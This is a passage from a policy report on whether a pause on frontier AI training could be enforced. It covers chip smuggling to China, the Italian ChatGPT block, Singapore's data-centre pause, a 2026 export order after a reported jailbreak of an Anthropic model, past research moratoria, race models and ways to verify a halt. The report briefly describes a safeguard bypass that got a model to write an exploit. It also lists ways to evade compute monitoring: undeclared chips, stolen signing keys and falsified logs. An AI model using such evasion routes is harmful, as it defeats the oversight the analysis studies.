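Epoch AI estimated the scale of chip smuggling in two ways. It first counted the chips that indictments and press investigations said had left legitimate supply chains, then scaled up the total, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. It also multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many H100 chips) by the end of 2025, and the second about 700,000. Epoch AI combined them into an estimate of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

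The central estimate of smuggled compute is roughly a third of China's total, about as much as Elon Musk's company xAI had at the time. Smuggling grew from an estimated 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Epoch AI attributes part of the increase to tighter rules, which gave smugglers more business.

Trade statistics provide some independent evidence of chip smuggling into China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

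The share of the restricted trade that moved into smuggling also depends on how many chips China would have bought legally without the controls, which nobody knows. If China would have acquired a fifth of the world's AI compute, that would be about 4.4 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's figures imply that it got about 1.2 million from legal imports and its own factories. On that assumption, the controls would have kept out 3.2 million, and smugglers would have replaced about a fifth of that. Using the ends of Epoch AI's range, the share runs from about a tenth to a half.

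Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them. They need a licence to install advanced chips at their own data centres in any country, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) repeated in guidance in May. But until November 2026 they could generally rent the same chips in foreign data centres they did not own.

How much US compute China rents is unknown. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives rough bounds of 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. At the low end, China gets about as much compute from renting as from smuggling. At the high end, rented compute would far exceed all the compute inside the country, and the controls would have achieved much less than the figures for chips in China suggest.

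A rule that took effect on 19 November is supposed to close this gap. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Secretary considers these five countries unusually likely to let chips through to others, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The rule has been in force for only two weeks, which is too short a time to measure its effect.

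### Chinese chipmaking

Controls on American chips gave Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips, and the Chinese government has also pushed them to do so. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

Huawei cannot make nearly enough chips to replace Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects it to produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its output would have the computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, compared with about 23 million for Nvidia's output. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Its leading chip of 2025 used processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea, and Epoch AI expects the company to use up its stockpile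 of foreign parts in 2026. If it then had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

US rules also keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. Without that restriction, the controls on chip sales might have moved production to Chinese factories. Anyone designing a halt around chips would need to control the machines as well, for the same reason.

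### What the chip controls suggest about a halt

The controls show that a government can keep a large amount of compute away from a rival for years, even when the rival has strong reasons to want it. A halt would have to meet a stricter standard, because a ban on large training runs fails if one group gets enough chips for one run, while a country that only wants to stay ahead can tolerate some smuggling.

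A small number of smuggled chips can be enough to reach a proposed treaty limit. Epoch AI mentions a 2024 press report in which a Chinese vendor described a single order of 2,000 smuggled chips. If those were H100s running at half their full rate, they would perform 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, in under 12 days.

A joint halt would probably be harder for smugglers to evade. Selling controlled chips is legal inside China, so a broker there has little to fear from the police. If China had agreed to a halt, its government would have its own reasons to find the chips. The present controls provide no evidence of how well that would work, because one country imposed them on another. They also do not restrict what American companies train.

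### Italy's block on ChatGPT

The Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023. It argued that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train its models. OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns, and Italians regained access in late April.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used Italy's block on ChatGPT to measure how much programmers relied on it. They compared changes in activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, between Italy and nearby countries over the same days. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days and then recovered.

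That figure covers only releases, meaning finished versions of a program that others can install, by users who had listed an employer or other organisation. About 2.4% of these users published a release on a given day, so the fall was about 1.2 percentage points. Their other activity did not change significantly, and neither did the output of users who had listed no organisation.

Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this analysis with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They followed more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain, and compared the four working days after the block with four the week before. They found no significant effect on overall output, but Italians closed fewer issues, which are reported bugs and other open tasks. The chance that a user closed one on a given day fell by about 0.45 percentage points, from an average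 of 1.4%.

Less experienced programmers did slightly better. They became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted a larger share of the changes they suggested. Kreitmeir and Raschky think ChatGPT may have been giving beginners faulty code that they could not correct, though it might simply have distracted them. Programmers now use far more capable models for far more of their work, so a similar block today could disrupt their work much more.

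Many Italians looked for a way round the block. The simplest was a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the block, Google searches about VPNs were 52 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than the economists would have expected without it. Over the week, they averaged about 21 points higher. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals its users' locations, rose by roughly a tenth. The economists had no daily figures for VPN use, so they could not tell how many people got back to ChatGPT. Many employers forbid such tools on work computers, and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout.

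Italy's block gave OpenAI a reason to change its privacy practices, but it did not limit development or slow the company's research, because OpenAI could still train models in the United States and sell them outside Italy. The case is most useful as evidence about the harm a halt might do. The first estimate of the block's harm was alarming and came out within three weeks, but a larger sample did not support it.

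### Singapore's pause on data centres

In 2019 Singapore's government stopped approving new data centres. The centres used a lot of electricity and water, which made it harder for the small country to meet its climate targets. iTnews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand* cites a report that developers had been adding roughly 150 megawatts of capacity a year. By 2021 the country had about 1,000 megawatts in all, according to Rajah & Tann's *Building Green Data Centres* (2022).

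The pause was slow to reduce data centre openings because companies could finish projects they had already started. The property firm JLL lists three data centres that opened in 2021, a Google site that opened in August 2022 and a Meta site due in 2023. A halt on only new approvals for AI data centres would probably have a similar delay. The bill that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March 2026 would reduce openings sooner because it would also stop construction and upgrades.

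Meanwhile, developers went to Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. DC Byte (2024), a market research firm, reported that Johor had more than 1,500 megawatts of capacity by February 2024, most of it added in the previous three years. The credit-rating agency Moody's attributed part of Malaysia's growth directly to the pause. It gave the example of GDS, a data-centre company that invested about $3 billion in two Johor sites (The Star, *Moody's Ratings*, 2024).

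At the earlier rate, Singapore would have added about 450 megawatts in three years. Johor's total of 1,500 megawatts is more than three times that, so all of the halted construction could have moved there. But that total includes sites still under construction or only planned, and about two of the three years of fast growth came after Singapore had begun accepting projects again. Johor also had cheaper land and offered incentives, and demand for AI was rising everywhere, so some of those data centres would have gone there anyway.

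After lifting the pause in 2022, Singapore chose projects selectively and set new efficiency requirements instead of returning to the old system, according to Rajah & Tann's *Rise of Johor as Data Centre Hub* (2024). In May 2024, Singapore announced plans for at least 300 more megawatts, about two years' growth at the old rate. Developers who wanted to build faster still had a reason to go to Johor.

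The shift of data centre growth to Johor was not a great failure for Singapore, because the government wanted to limit electricity use at home. But a halt meant to prevent a dangerous AI system would achieve nothing if the same system were built in a data centre across the strait. The comparison is limited because most of these data centres ran ordinary internet services, and Singapore had only a small part of the world's capacity. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, and no neighbour could take that over as quickly as Johor took over Singapore's growth.

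### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave a few trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defending computer systems. Three days later the US government placed both under export controls.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, the company cut off everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the US use of export controls and advised AI developers to consider whether they need to know their users' nationality.

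The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic then tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable models found the same weaknesses, and all of the models could write the same exploit, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and a small, older Anthropic model. If Anthropic's results are right, anyone who wanted this help could have got it elsewhere throughout the suspension, though Anthropic had an interest in showing this because it wanted its models back on sale.

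The order covered only two models, so customers could switch to older Claude models or to rivals. Anthropic published no figures on how many did so. It reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google joined it in drafting a common scale for the severity of such bypasses, because neither developers nor governments had an agreed standard for when to act.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had withdrawn it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). In practice, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often, and these go to an older model instead. Anthropic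 also promised the government early access to future models, along with staff and computing power to test them.

Of the four cases, this one comes closest to an emergency halt, and it shows that the US government can make a leading developer withdraw a model within a day. The company complied at once, although it thought the danger was minor. But an order on access does not stop a developer from training models, and this one did not restrict any other company. Three weeks was long enough to fix one known fault, but there is no ready fix for the alignment problems that a longer halt is supposed to give researchers time to work on.

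### How easily each activity could move

Italian programmers could get round their block in minutes by using a VPN or another coding assistant. The June order was nearly as easy to get round, because models that could do the same task were already on sale. Companies that wanted to build in Singapore needed land, electricity and years of construction, but they could build a short drive away instead. Chips were the hardest to replace. Chinese buyers had plenty of money and government support, but still got only some of the chips they wanted.

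Frontier training needs both chips and sites. A country that banned large training runs at home but let its companies take their chips abroad would be in much the same position as Singapore. It would do better if it also controlled the chips, because it could then restrict training wherever it moved. None of the governments in these four cases tried to stop researchers from changing jobs or countries, so the cases are not evidence for or against Belrose's prediction that some would leave to escape a pause.

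The November chip rule already covers Johor, since Malaysia is one of the five countries to which chip exports now need a licence. But Morrison Foerster notes an exclusion for qualifying users headquartered in the United States, for whom exporters only have to file reports. That exclusion makes sense in a rule aimed at China. If the United States halted training at home, however, the exclusion would let American developers ship their chips to Malaysia and continue training there, unless the government removed it first.

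## What happened when other technologies were paused

No restriction on AI or computing so far has stopped research itself. But scientists and governments have halted research in biology and on nuclear weapons, and people on both sides of the AI debate cite these halts as precedents.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to combine bacterial genes with those of a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. A colleague warned that the new DNA might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg postponed the work because he could not be certain that his staff were safe.

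In July 1974 Berg and a few colleagues published a letter that asked biologists everywhere to stop certain experiments until an international meeting could assess the hazards. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these were experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that could make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Other work with recombinant DNA could continue. The pause was voluntary, but *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan's paper for a US bioethics commission, reports no known violation.

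The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and most agreed to resume the work under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, adopted their draft rules as an interim measure and issued full guidelines in 1976. As the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains, the guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks and protective clothing. Some experiments also required bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

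Nobody is known to have moved abroad to escape the pause, but the later rules did send some work overseas. In 1978 Walter Gilbert of Harvard took a team to England to try to make bacteria produce human insulin. The Harvard Crimson's *Sorry It Sort of Leaked* (1978) attributes the move to Britain's less stringent regulations. In the DNA Learning Center interview *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, Gilbert recalls that the team needed a laboratory of the highest security level and found one at Porton Down, Britain's germ-warfare establishment. The experiment failed after a month.

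Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, broke American rules in 1980 by putting recombinant DNA into one patient in Israel and another in Italy. The rules applied even abroad, because they covered anything made with federal research money and any researcher at a university that had agreed to follow them. He lost several grants and resigned as head of his department.

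Competition also put pressure on the rules. In 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher in San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using carrier DNA that NIH had approved but not yet certified, apparently without knowing the difference between approval and certification. He destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified carrier. Cook-Deegan describes the certified carrier as technically inferior and less safe.

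Within a few years, researchers concluded from experience that the dangers were minimal. The pause therefore probably prevented little harm, although nobody could have known that in 1974. Berg thought the scientists' caution had reassured the public. But Fredrickson, who ran NIH at the time, recalls the aftermath in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) as half a decade of "recriminations and anxiety", with hearings, lawsuits and failed bills in Congress.

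### Nuclear tests

The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. That summer, Soviet and Western scientists agreed that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions as small as five kilotons. The United States and Britain then joined a moratorium while the three governments negotiated a permanent ban. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), all three carried out last-minute tests before the talks opened on 31 October.

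The Soviet Union ended the moratorium on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* reports that a Soviet negotiator explained that the United States was ahead in weapons development and could not be allowed to stay there. The Soviet Union had used the halt to prepare for new tests. An American official said in a discussion recorded in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament* that Soviet design work had obviously continued since 1958, and that preparations for the tests had probably been under way since the spring. Glenn Seaborg, the head of the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, worried most that a treaty would not stop the Soviet Union from preparing another series.

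President Kennedy ordered underground tests within days. The two countries exploded more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. From 1953 to 1958 they and Britain had carried out 231 atmospheric tests, or about 39 a year. The average from 1959 to 1962 was still more than 50 a year, even though the moratorium covered most of that period. By that count, the later tests more than made up for the halt. The comparison is rough, since the earlier figure leaves out underground tests, and the crises over Berlin and Cuba would have encouraged testing even without the moratorium.

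Talks on a complete nuclear test ban failed over inspections. The United States wanted them because an underground test can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. It asked for 20 inspections a year and later for eight to ten. The Soviet Union offered two or three, then none. The US Air Force had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, which made the problem look worse than it was, and secrecy hid the mistake for several years.

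In August 1963 the three governments settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. The treaty reduced the harm from fallout. Burr and Montford cite a US government study which tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 American cancer deaths. But the arms race continued, and Burr and Montford think the treaty even helped it by making underground tests routine. France and China refused to sign, and together carried out more than 70 further tests in the atmosphere. These tests don't count as displacement, because both countries wanted their own weapons regardless of the treaty.

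### Research that makes viruses more dangerous

Some gain-of-function research alters a virus to find out what would make it spread more easily or cause worse disease. In 2011 two teams reported that they had made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which ended up lasting a year.

The US government imposed a broader pause in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at its own laboratories. It stopped funding experiments that were likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. This halted 21 projects, but NIH later let ten of them resume. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for such experiments.

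The pause applied to some foreign laboratories because they depended on American grants, but it did not bind anyone with other funding. It was also unclear which research the pause covered. In 2016 NIH decided that it did not cover bat coronavirus research that the agency was funding in Wuhan, China, through the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance. Critics still dispute that decision. The grant began before the pause, so the pause did not drive that work abroad, and there is no good measurement of how much other work moved.

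No one can say how far the pause reduced the chance of a pandemic either. A laboratory accident on that scale is so unlikely in any three years that its absence doesn't show the pause worked. The review did not settle the argument, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

### Cloning and heritable gene editing

After scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning and asked private laboratories to hold off too. Many countries outlawed human cloning, although the US Congress never did. Nobody has credibly shown that a cloned human has been born. Scientists gave up little by holding off. Cook-Deegan wrote in 1997 that it was hard to imagine an urgent medical reason to clone anyone.

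Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so later generations inherit the change. Germany had made it a crime by 1997, and the US committee that reviewed gene therapy would not consider proposals for it "at present". In 2015 an international summit of scientists called it irresponsible to go ahead before the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed to it.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines already forbade this. He Jiankui had told several foreign scientists about the plan, but the public learned of it only after the birth. A third child followed in 2019. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later added a specific offence for such work to its criminal law.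 By 2025 no other scientist had announced the birth of a child from an edited embryo.

These bans also affected a treatment that lawmakers did not have in mind. Some women carry faulty genes in their mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, and pass on disease to their children. Doctors can avoid this by moving the mother's main chromosomes into a donor's egg, but any daughter will pass on the donor's mitochondria. Cook-Deegan warned in 1997 that German law probably made this a crime. Britain changed its own law to allow the treatment in 2015. The US Congress blocked it the same year through a one-year spending bill and has repeatedly renewed the block. In 2016 a New York doctor announced a birth by this method after transferring the embryo to the mother in Mexico.

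### Stem cells and the measurement of displacement

Embryonic stem cells can grow into almost any type of cell in the body, but scientists usually destroy a human embryo to obtain them. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for embryonic stem cell research to 21 existing cell lines (populations of cells that laboratories keep growing), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research*. States, companies and donors could still fund research on other lines.

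Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much research the United States lost. They took 16 major papers on human embryonic stem cells from before the policy and counted the later papers that cited them, in the United States and abroad. To get an idea of how the American share of the citing papers would have changed without the policy, they did the same for 51 major papers on RNA interference, a method of switching genes off. American scientists had pioneered both fields around 1998, but Bush's policy affected only stem cells.

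After this correction, American output relative to research abroad was 51% lower in 2001, 59% lower in 2002 and 2003, and 29% lower from 2004 to 2007. In 2007 taken alone, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The policy was announced in August 2001, so it could hardly have halved the papers published that year. Furman and colleagues suggest that uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration put grant applications on hold, had already discouraged researchers.

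The top 25 American universities recovered almost fully, while other institutions recovered only in part. Harvard opened a stem cell institute in 2004, had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, and kept the restricted work physically separate from federally funded work. Collaborating with foreign colleagues was another way around the limit, and papers that Americans wrote with them fell behind only in 2001.

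These percentages compare American work with foreign work. A gap can appear because Americans do less or because foreigners do more, so the percentages don't show what share of American work moved abroad.

*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) looked at a longer period and found no significant overall effect. Americans contributed to 34% of the world's papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010, the same share as in RNA interference. The two studies can be reconciled because the field produced only 42 of its 1,847 papers up to 2010 in its first five years, so the total mostly reflects the years after the recovery.

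Vakili and colleagues think the policy mainly changed where the work took place. Within the United States, it became concentrated in states that funded it, especially California. They also compared countries by how strictly they regulated the research. The ten strictest, many of which had made it illegal, produced 25% of papers on RNA interference but only 11% of those on embryonic stem cells. The 34 permissive countries produced 37% of the RNA interference papers and 54% of the stem cell papers. Laws against the research therefore seem to have reduced it at home far more than the American funding limit did, but they did not stop the field from growing elsewhere. Public opposition in the strict countries may also have discouraged scientists there.

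### How the halts ended

Matthew Barnett, another participant in the September 2023 forum debate, divides moratoria into those that governments or scientists soon lift and those that become bans with no clear end. Barnett puts the 1974 DNA pause and the 2014 virus pause in the first group, and the nuclear test moratorium and the restrictions on cloning and heritable editing in the second. Barnett fears that an AI pause could end up in the second group even if its supporters wanted it to be short.

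That warning is fair, but several cases don't fit it. The nuclear moratorium collapsed after less than three years, and the treaty that followed made only part of it permanent. The stem cell limit had no end date, yet President Obama lifted it in 2009. The virus pause ended and then came back in another form.

How long a halt lasts seems to depend largely on who has to act to end it. The DNA pause was tied to a meeting, and its organisers wanted to return to their experiments. By contrast, US federal rules from the 1970s allowed funding for research on in vitro fertilisation only if an ethics board had reviewed the project. The board lost its budget in 1980 and nobody replaced it, so the review requirement became a ban on federal funding that lasted until 1993. Private clinics carried on without federal money, and the government lost most of its ability to monitor them.

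The Sanders-Casar bill has a similar weakness. Its pause can end only once a new department is operating, so a later Congress could turn the pause into a ban by not funding the department.

### How AI compares

In 1974 no company sold anything made with recombinant DNA. Stanford applied for a patent on the technique during the pause, and within three years the race to clone insulin was already putting pressure on the rules. Frontier AI already has paying customers and large investors. Cloning is an even weaker precedent, because hardly anyone wanted the product. Nuclear weapons are closer to AI in this respect because, although they had no market, governments wanted them badly enough to break a moratorium.

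The small number of AI developers is more encouraging. Only three governments had to agree to pause nuclear testing in 1958, and today only a few companies in a few countries can build a frontier model. But the biologists who paused some recombinant DNA research in the 1970s mostly depended on one funder, which could punish anyone who broke the rules. AI companies don't depend on government grants, so a government would need a law, or control over their chips, to have the same power over them.

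Detection shaped the 1963 treaty, which banned the tests that each side could detect from outside and still allowed most of those it could not. He Jiankui's experiment was much easier to hide, since it needed only a small laboratory and a fertility clinic. AI falls between these two cases. A large data centre is hard to conceal, but outsiders cannot easily tell what its chips are doing, and researchers can test new algorithms on far fewer chips.

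There is also much less agreement about the danger than there was in 1974, when leaders in the research asked for a pause in it themselves. Biologists could test their fears fairly safely. A committee of the European organisation EMBO arranged an experiment in which a researcher put a tumour virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice in a secure laboratory to see whether the mice fell ill. The committee concluded that the American rules were excessive. AI researchers can test today's models for dangerous behaviour, but they have no safe way to find out whether people could control a superintelligence.

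Because of these differences, the DNA pause is poor evidence that AI companies would stop voluntarily, and the absence of cloned humans is poor evidence that a ban would hold against strong demand. The Soviet preparations are more relevant, because a halt to training runs alone would also leave developers free to prepare for the next run. Rivals would have to restrict that preparation too, or accept that some of the delay would disappear when the halt ended.

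The narrower conclusion from the stem cell figures is that when a government restricted one source of support, the richest institutions found others within a few years, while weaker ones fell behind. A limit on AI that left similar alternatives open would probably also do least to slow the richest developers, who are the ones it is meant to restrain. Cline's case suggests that a government can address displacement by writing rules that also apply to its own researchers and companies abroad. The United States could apply a halt to American developers wherever they train their models.

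The precedents provide the least evidence on whether a halt would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Nuclear fallout was already harming people, so researchers could estimate the damage the test ban helped to limit. The epidemics that biologists feared from recombinant DNA never occurred, either before the pause or after the work resumed, so researchers cannot tell how much the seven-month pause improved safety.

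## Whether rivals would also stop, and how a halt could be checked

Whether rivals would join a halt depends on what each gains by stopping and whether each can find out what the others are doing.

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, offers two well-known models. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will help and a hare if not. Once both are hunting the stag, neither gains by leaving, so they can keep cooperating without enforcement.

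People often treat AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith thinks this can make the situation look harder than it is, because a country that rushes ahead alone may still cause its own extinction.

### A game between two countries

In Carlsmith's invented example, the chance of extinction is 50% if country A builds superintelligence first, 60% if country B does, and 10% if neither rushes. From A's point of view, let extinction be worth 0 and survival be worth 1 in a world order led by A, *s* in a shared order, and *r* in one led by B.

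If B holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to A, and holding back is worth 0.9 × *s*. Holding back is therefore better for A if *s* is more than 5/9, or about 0.56.

If B rushes, holding back is worth 0.4 × *r* to A, because A has a 40% chance of surviving in a world that B leads. Rushing gives A some chance of finishing first, an outcome worth 0.5. Since 0.4 × *r* is at most 0.4, A does better by rushing.

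Suppose A values an order led by B at 0.2 and a shared order at 0.6, halfway between 0.2 and 1, and each country is equally likely to win a race. The expected values for A are then:

| | B holds back | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| **A rushes** | 0.50 | 0.29 |

This is a stag hunt, since A's best choice is to do whatever B does. But if A thought an order led by B was as bad as extinction, *r* would be 0 and the halfway value of *s* would be 0.5. Holding back together would then be worth 0.45 to A, and rushing alone would be worth 0.5, so A would rush whatever B did. If B felt the same way, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma. With *s* halfway between the two extremes, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when *r* is below 1/9 and a stag hunt when it is above. A government that can barely tolerate its rival's leadership may therefore refuse to stop even if it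 fully accepts the danger.

Even in the stag hunt, with the values in the table, A should hold back only if it thinks B is more than 84% likely to do the same. If a shared order were worth 0.8 to A instead of 0.6, 49% would be enough. A more attractive agreement can therefore lower this threshold, and inspections can help A reach it by making A more confident that B will hold back.

The table assumes that a second competitor adds no danger. Carlsmith points out that the two countries' safety efforts might fail for different reasons. If both finished their projects and the risks were independent, the chance of survival would be 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. If A and B had equal chances of leading the world afterwards, A would do better to hold back even against a rushing rival, as long as *r* was above 1/3. If the same held for B, the only stable outcome would be for both to go slowly.

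The prospects are much worse if one government does not believe in the danger. If B thinks the chance of extinction is zero, it would rush even if A stopped, because it prefers its own leadership to a shared order. If B also thought it would probably win, it could prefer an open race to a joint halt, in which case inspections would not persuade it to sign. Better evidence of the danger might change its mind. Carlsmith adds that such a government could still want restraint for other reasons, such as stopping its rival from gaining military supremacy or limiting bioterrorism.

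In a stag hunt, a government that assumes its rival will race has a reason to race too, which then confirms the rival's own fears. The AI Futures Project's plan to pause early and then negotiate is meant to break this pattern. If negotiations fail and China seems determined to race regardless, Lifland proposes that the United States resume development as slowly as it can without losing. The American lead limits what the United States could lose by trying this, but only if the government notices in time that China has not stopped.

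### A race that nobody can leave

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the competition differently in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, no team has the option of stopping. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will be safe if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. A team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams.

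Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can overtake it by choosing a level just below *s* − *d*, which is then the follower's chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*) to the follower, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. To prevent the follower from overtaking, the leader must keep *s* at or below *d*/*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level can be at most 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.5 and the same enmity, the leader could be completely safe.

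Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger. More surprisingly, so can information about capabilities, because teams that know they are almost level have a strong reason to cut corners on safety. Inspectors can make it easier for a country to stop by revealing that its rival has stopped. But revealing that the rival is only a month behind may intensify the race if the agreement later fails. Carlsmith's game gives more reason for hope, mainly because it allows both countries to hold back.

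### Locating chips and watching data centres

Inspectors would start with chip manufacturers' sales records, which show how many chips each company made and who bought them. The owners would then declare where their chips are so that inspectors could count them and check serial numbers. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues covers how to find existing chips and bring them under monitoring. The United States and its allies can trace most of the foreign chips sold legally to China, but they would need access to Huawei's factories and suppliers to check China's own production.

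A chip could also help to prove its location. It would send a signed reply to a message from a server at a known place, and the delay would show the maximum distance between them. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The method does not work if the owner disconnects the chip or somebody steals the key that signs its replies.

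Undeclared chips are the greatest weakness at this stage, because 2,000 smuggled H100s could reach the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty in under 12 days.

Data centres are easier to find than individual chips. Satellites can photograph the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, and electricity companies know their largest customers. These methods work well for the biggest AI sites, but 2,000 H100 chips would need only around 3 megawatts, less than many ordinary commercial data centres use. A developer can also spread a training run across several smaller sites, although this makes it harder to run efficiently.

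Inspectors would have to go inside the sites to learn what the chips are doing, and some sites would be closed to foreigners. In June, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that eight American technology companies had just agreed to deploy their AI on the US military's classified networks, which makes their work harder to monitor. China presumably has secret military systems too.

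### Inspectors and approved models

Inspectors inside a company can learn much more, because they can read training code, follow plans for new models and talk to the engineers. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes could also publish their findings without the company's approval, apart from certain redactions. They could say publicly when a redaction mattered. But they see only the company that lets them in, so a government that wanted to cheat could move a few researchers and some undeclared chips to a separate laboratory.

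A company might also accept evaluators from METR but refuse inspectors from a rival country. Carlsmith expects this problem to be worst when a developer wants permission to build a more capable model. An international body would have to study the design to judge whether it was safe, and if some of the body's staff secretly worked for a rival government, they could pass the design to that government's hidden project. A country can largely avoid this problem domestically, because companies can submit secrets to a regulator that doesn't compete with them. Between countries, a ban on all new frontier training avoids it, because inspectors don't need to see any new designs.

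A rule that lets chips run existing models but not train new ones might be the easiest to inspect. During a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange information about how to adjust the model's weights. Chips that answer customers' questions need to communicate only within small groups. Inspectors could therefore restrict the connections between groups, so that the site could not efficiently use all its chips for one training run. Carlsmith cites a list of similar ideas from Aguirre, including chips that connect only to approved partners and meters that record how much a model is used.

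The operator could also log each request and reply. Inspectors would rerun a random sample with the approved model on their own hardware and check that the replies matched. If 5% of the log was false, a sample of 100 entries would have only a 0.6% chance of missing every false entry. Inspectors would also have to compare the log with the total work the chips could have done, because an operator could leave forbidden work out of the log.

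Yonadav Shavit proposed a method for checking training runs in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights held in their memory. The developer would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors could later use them to check whether an allowed run had produced those weights. The method depends on chips recording the fingerprints accurately and on inspectors knowing where the chips are.

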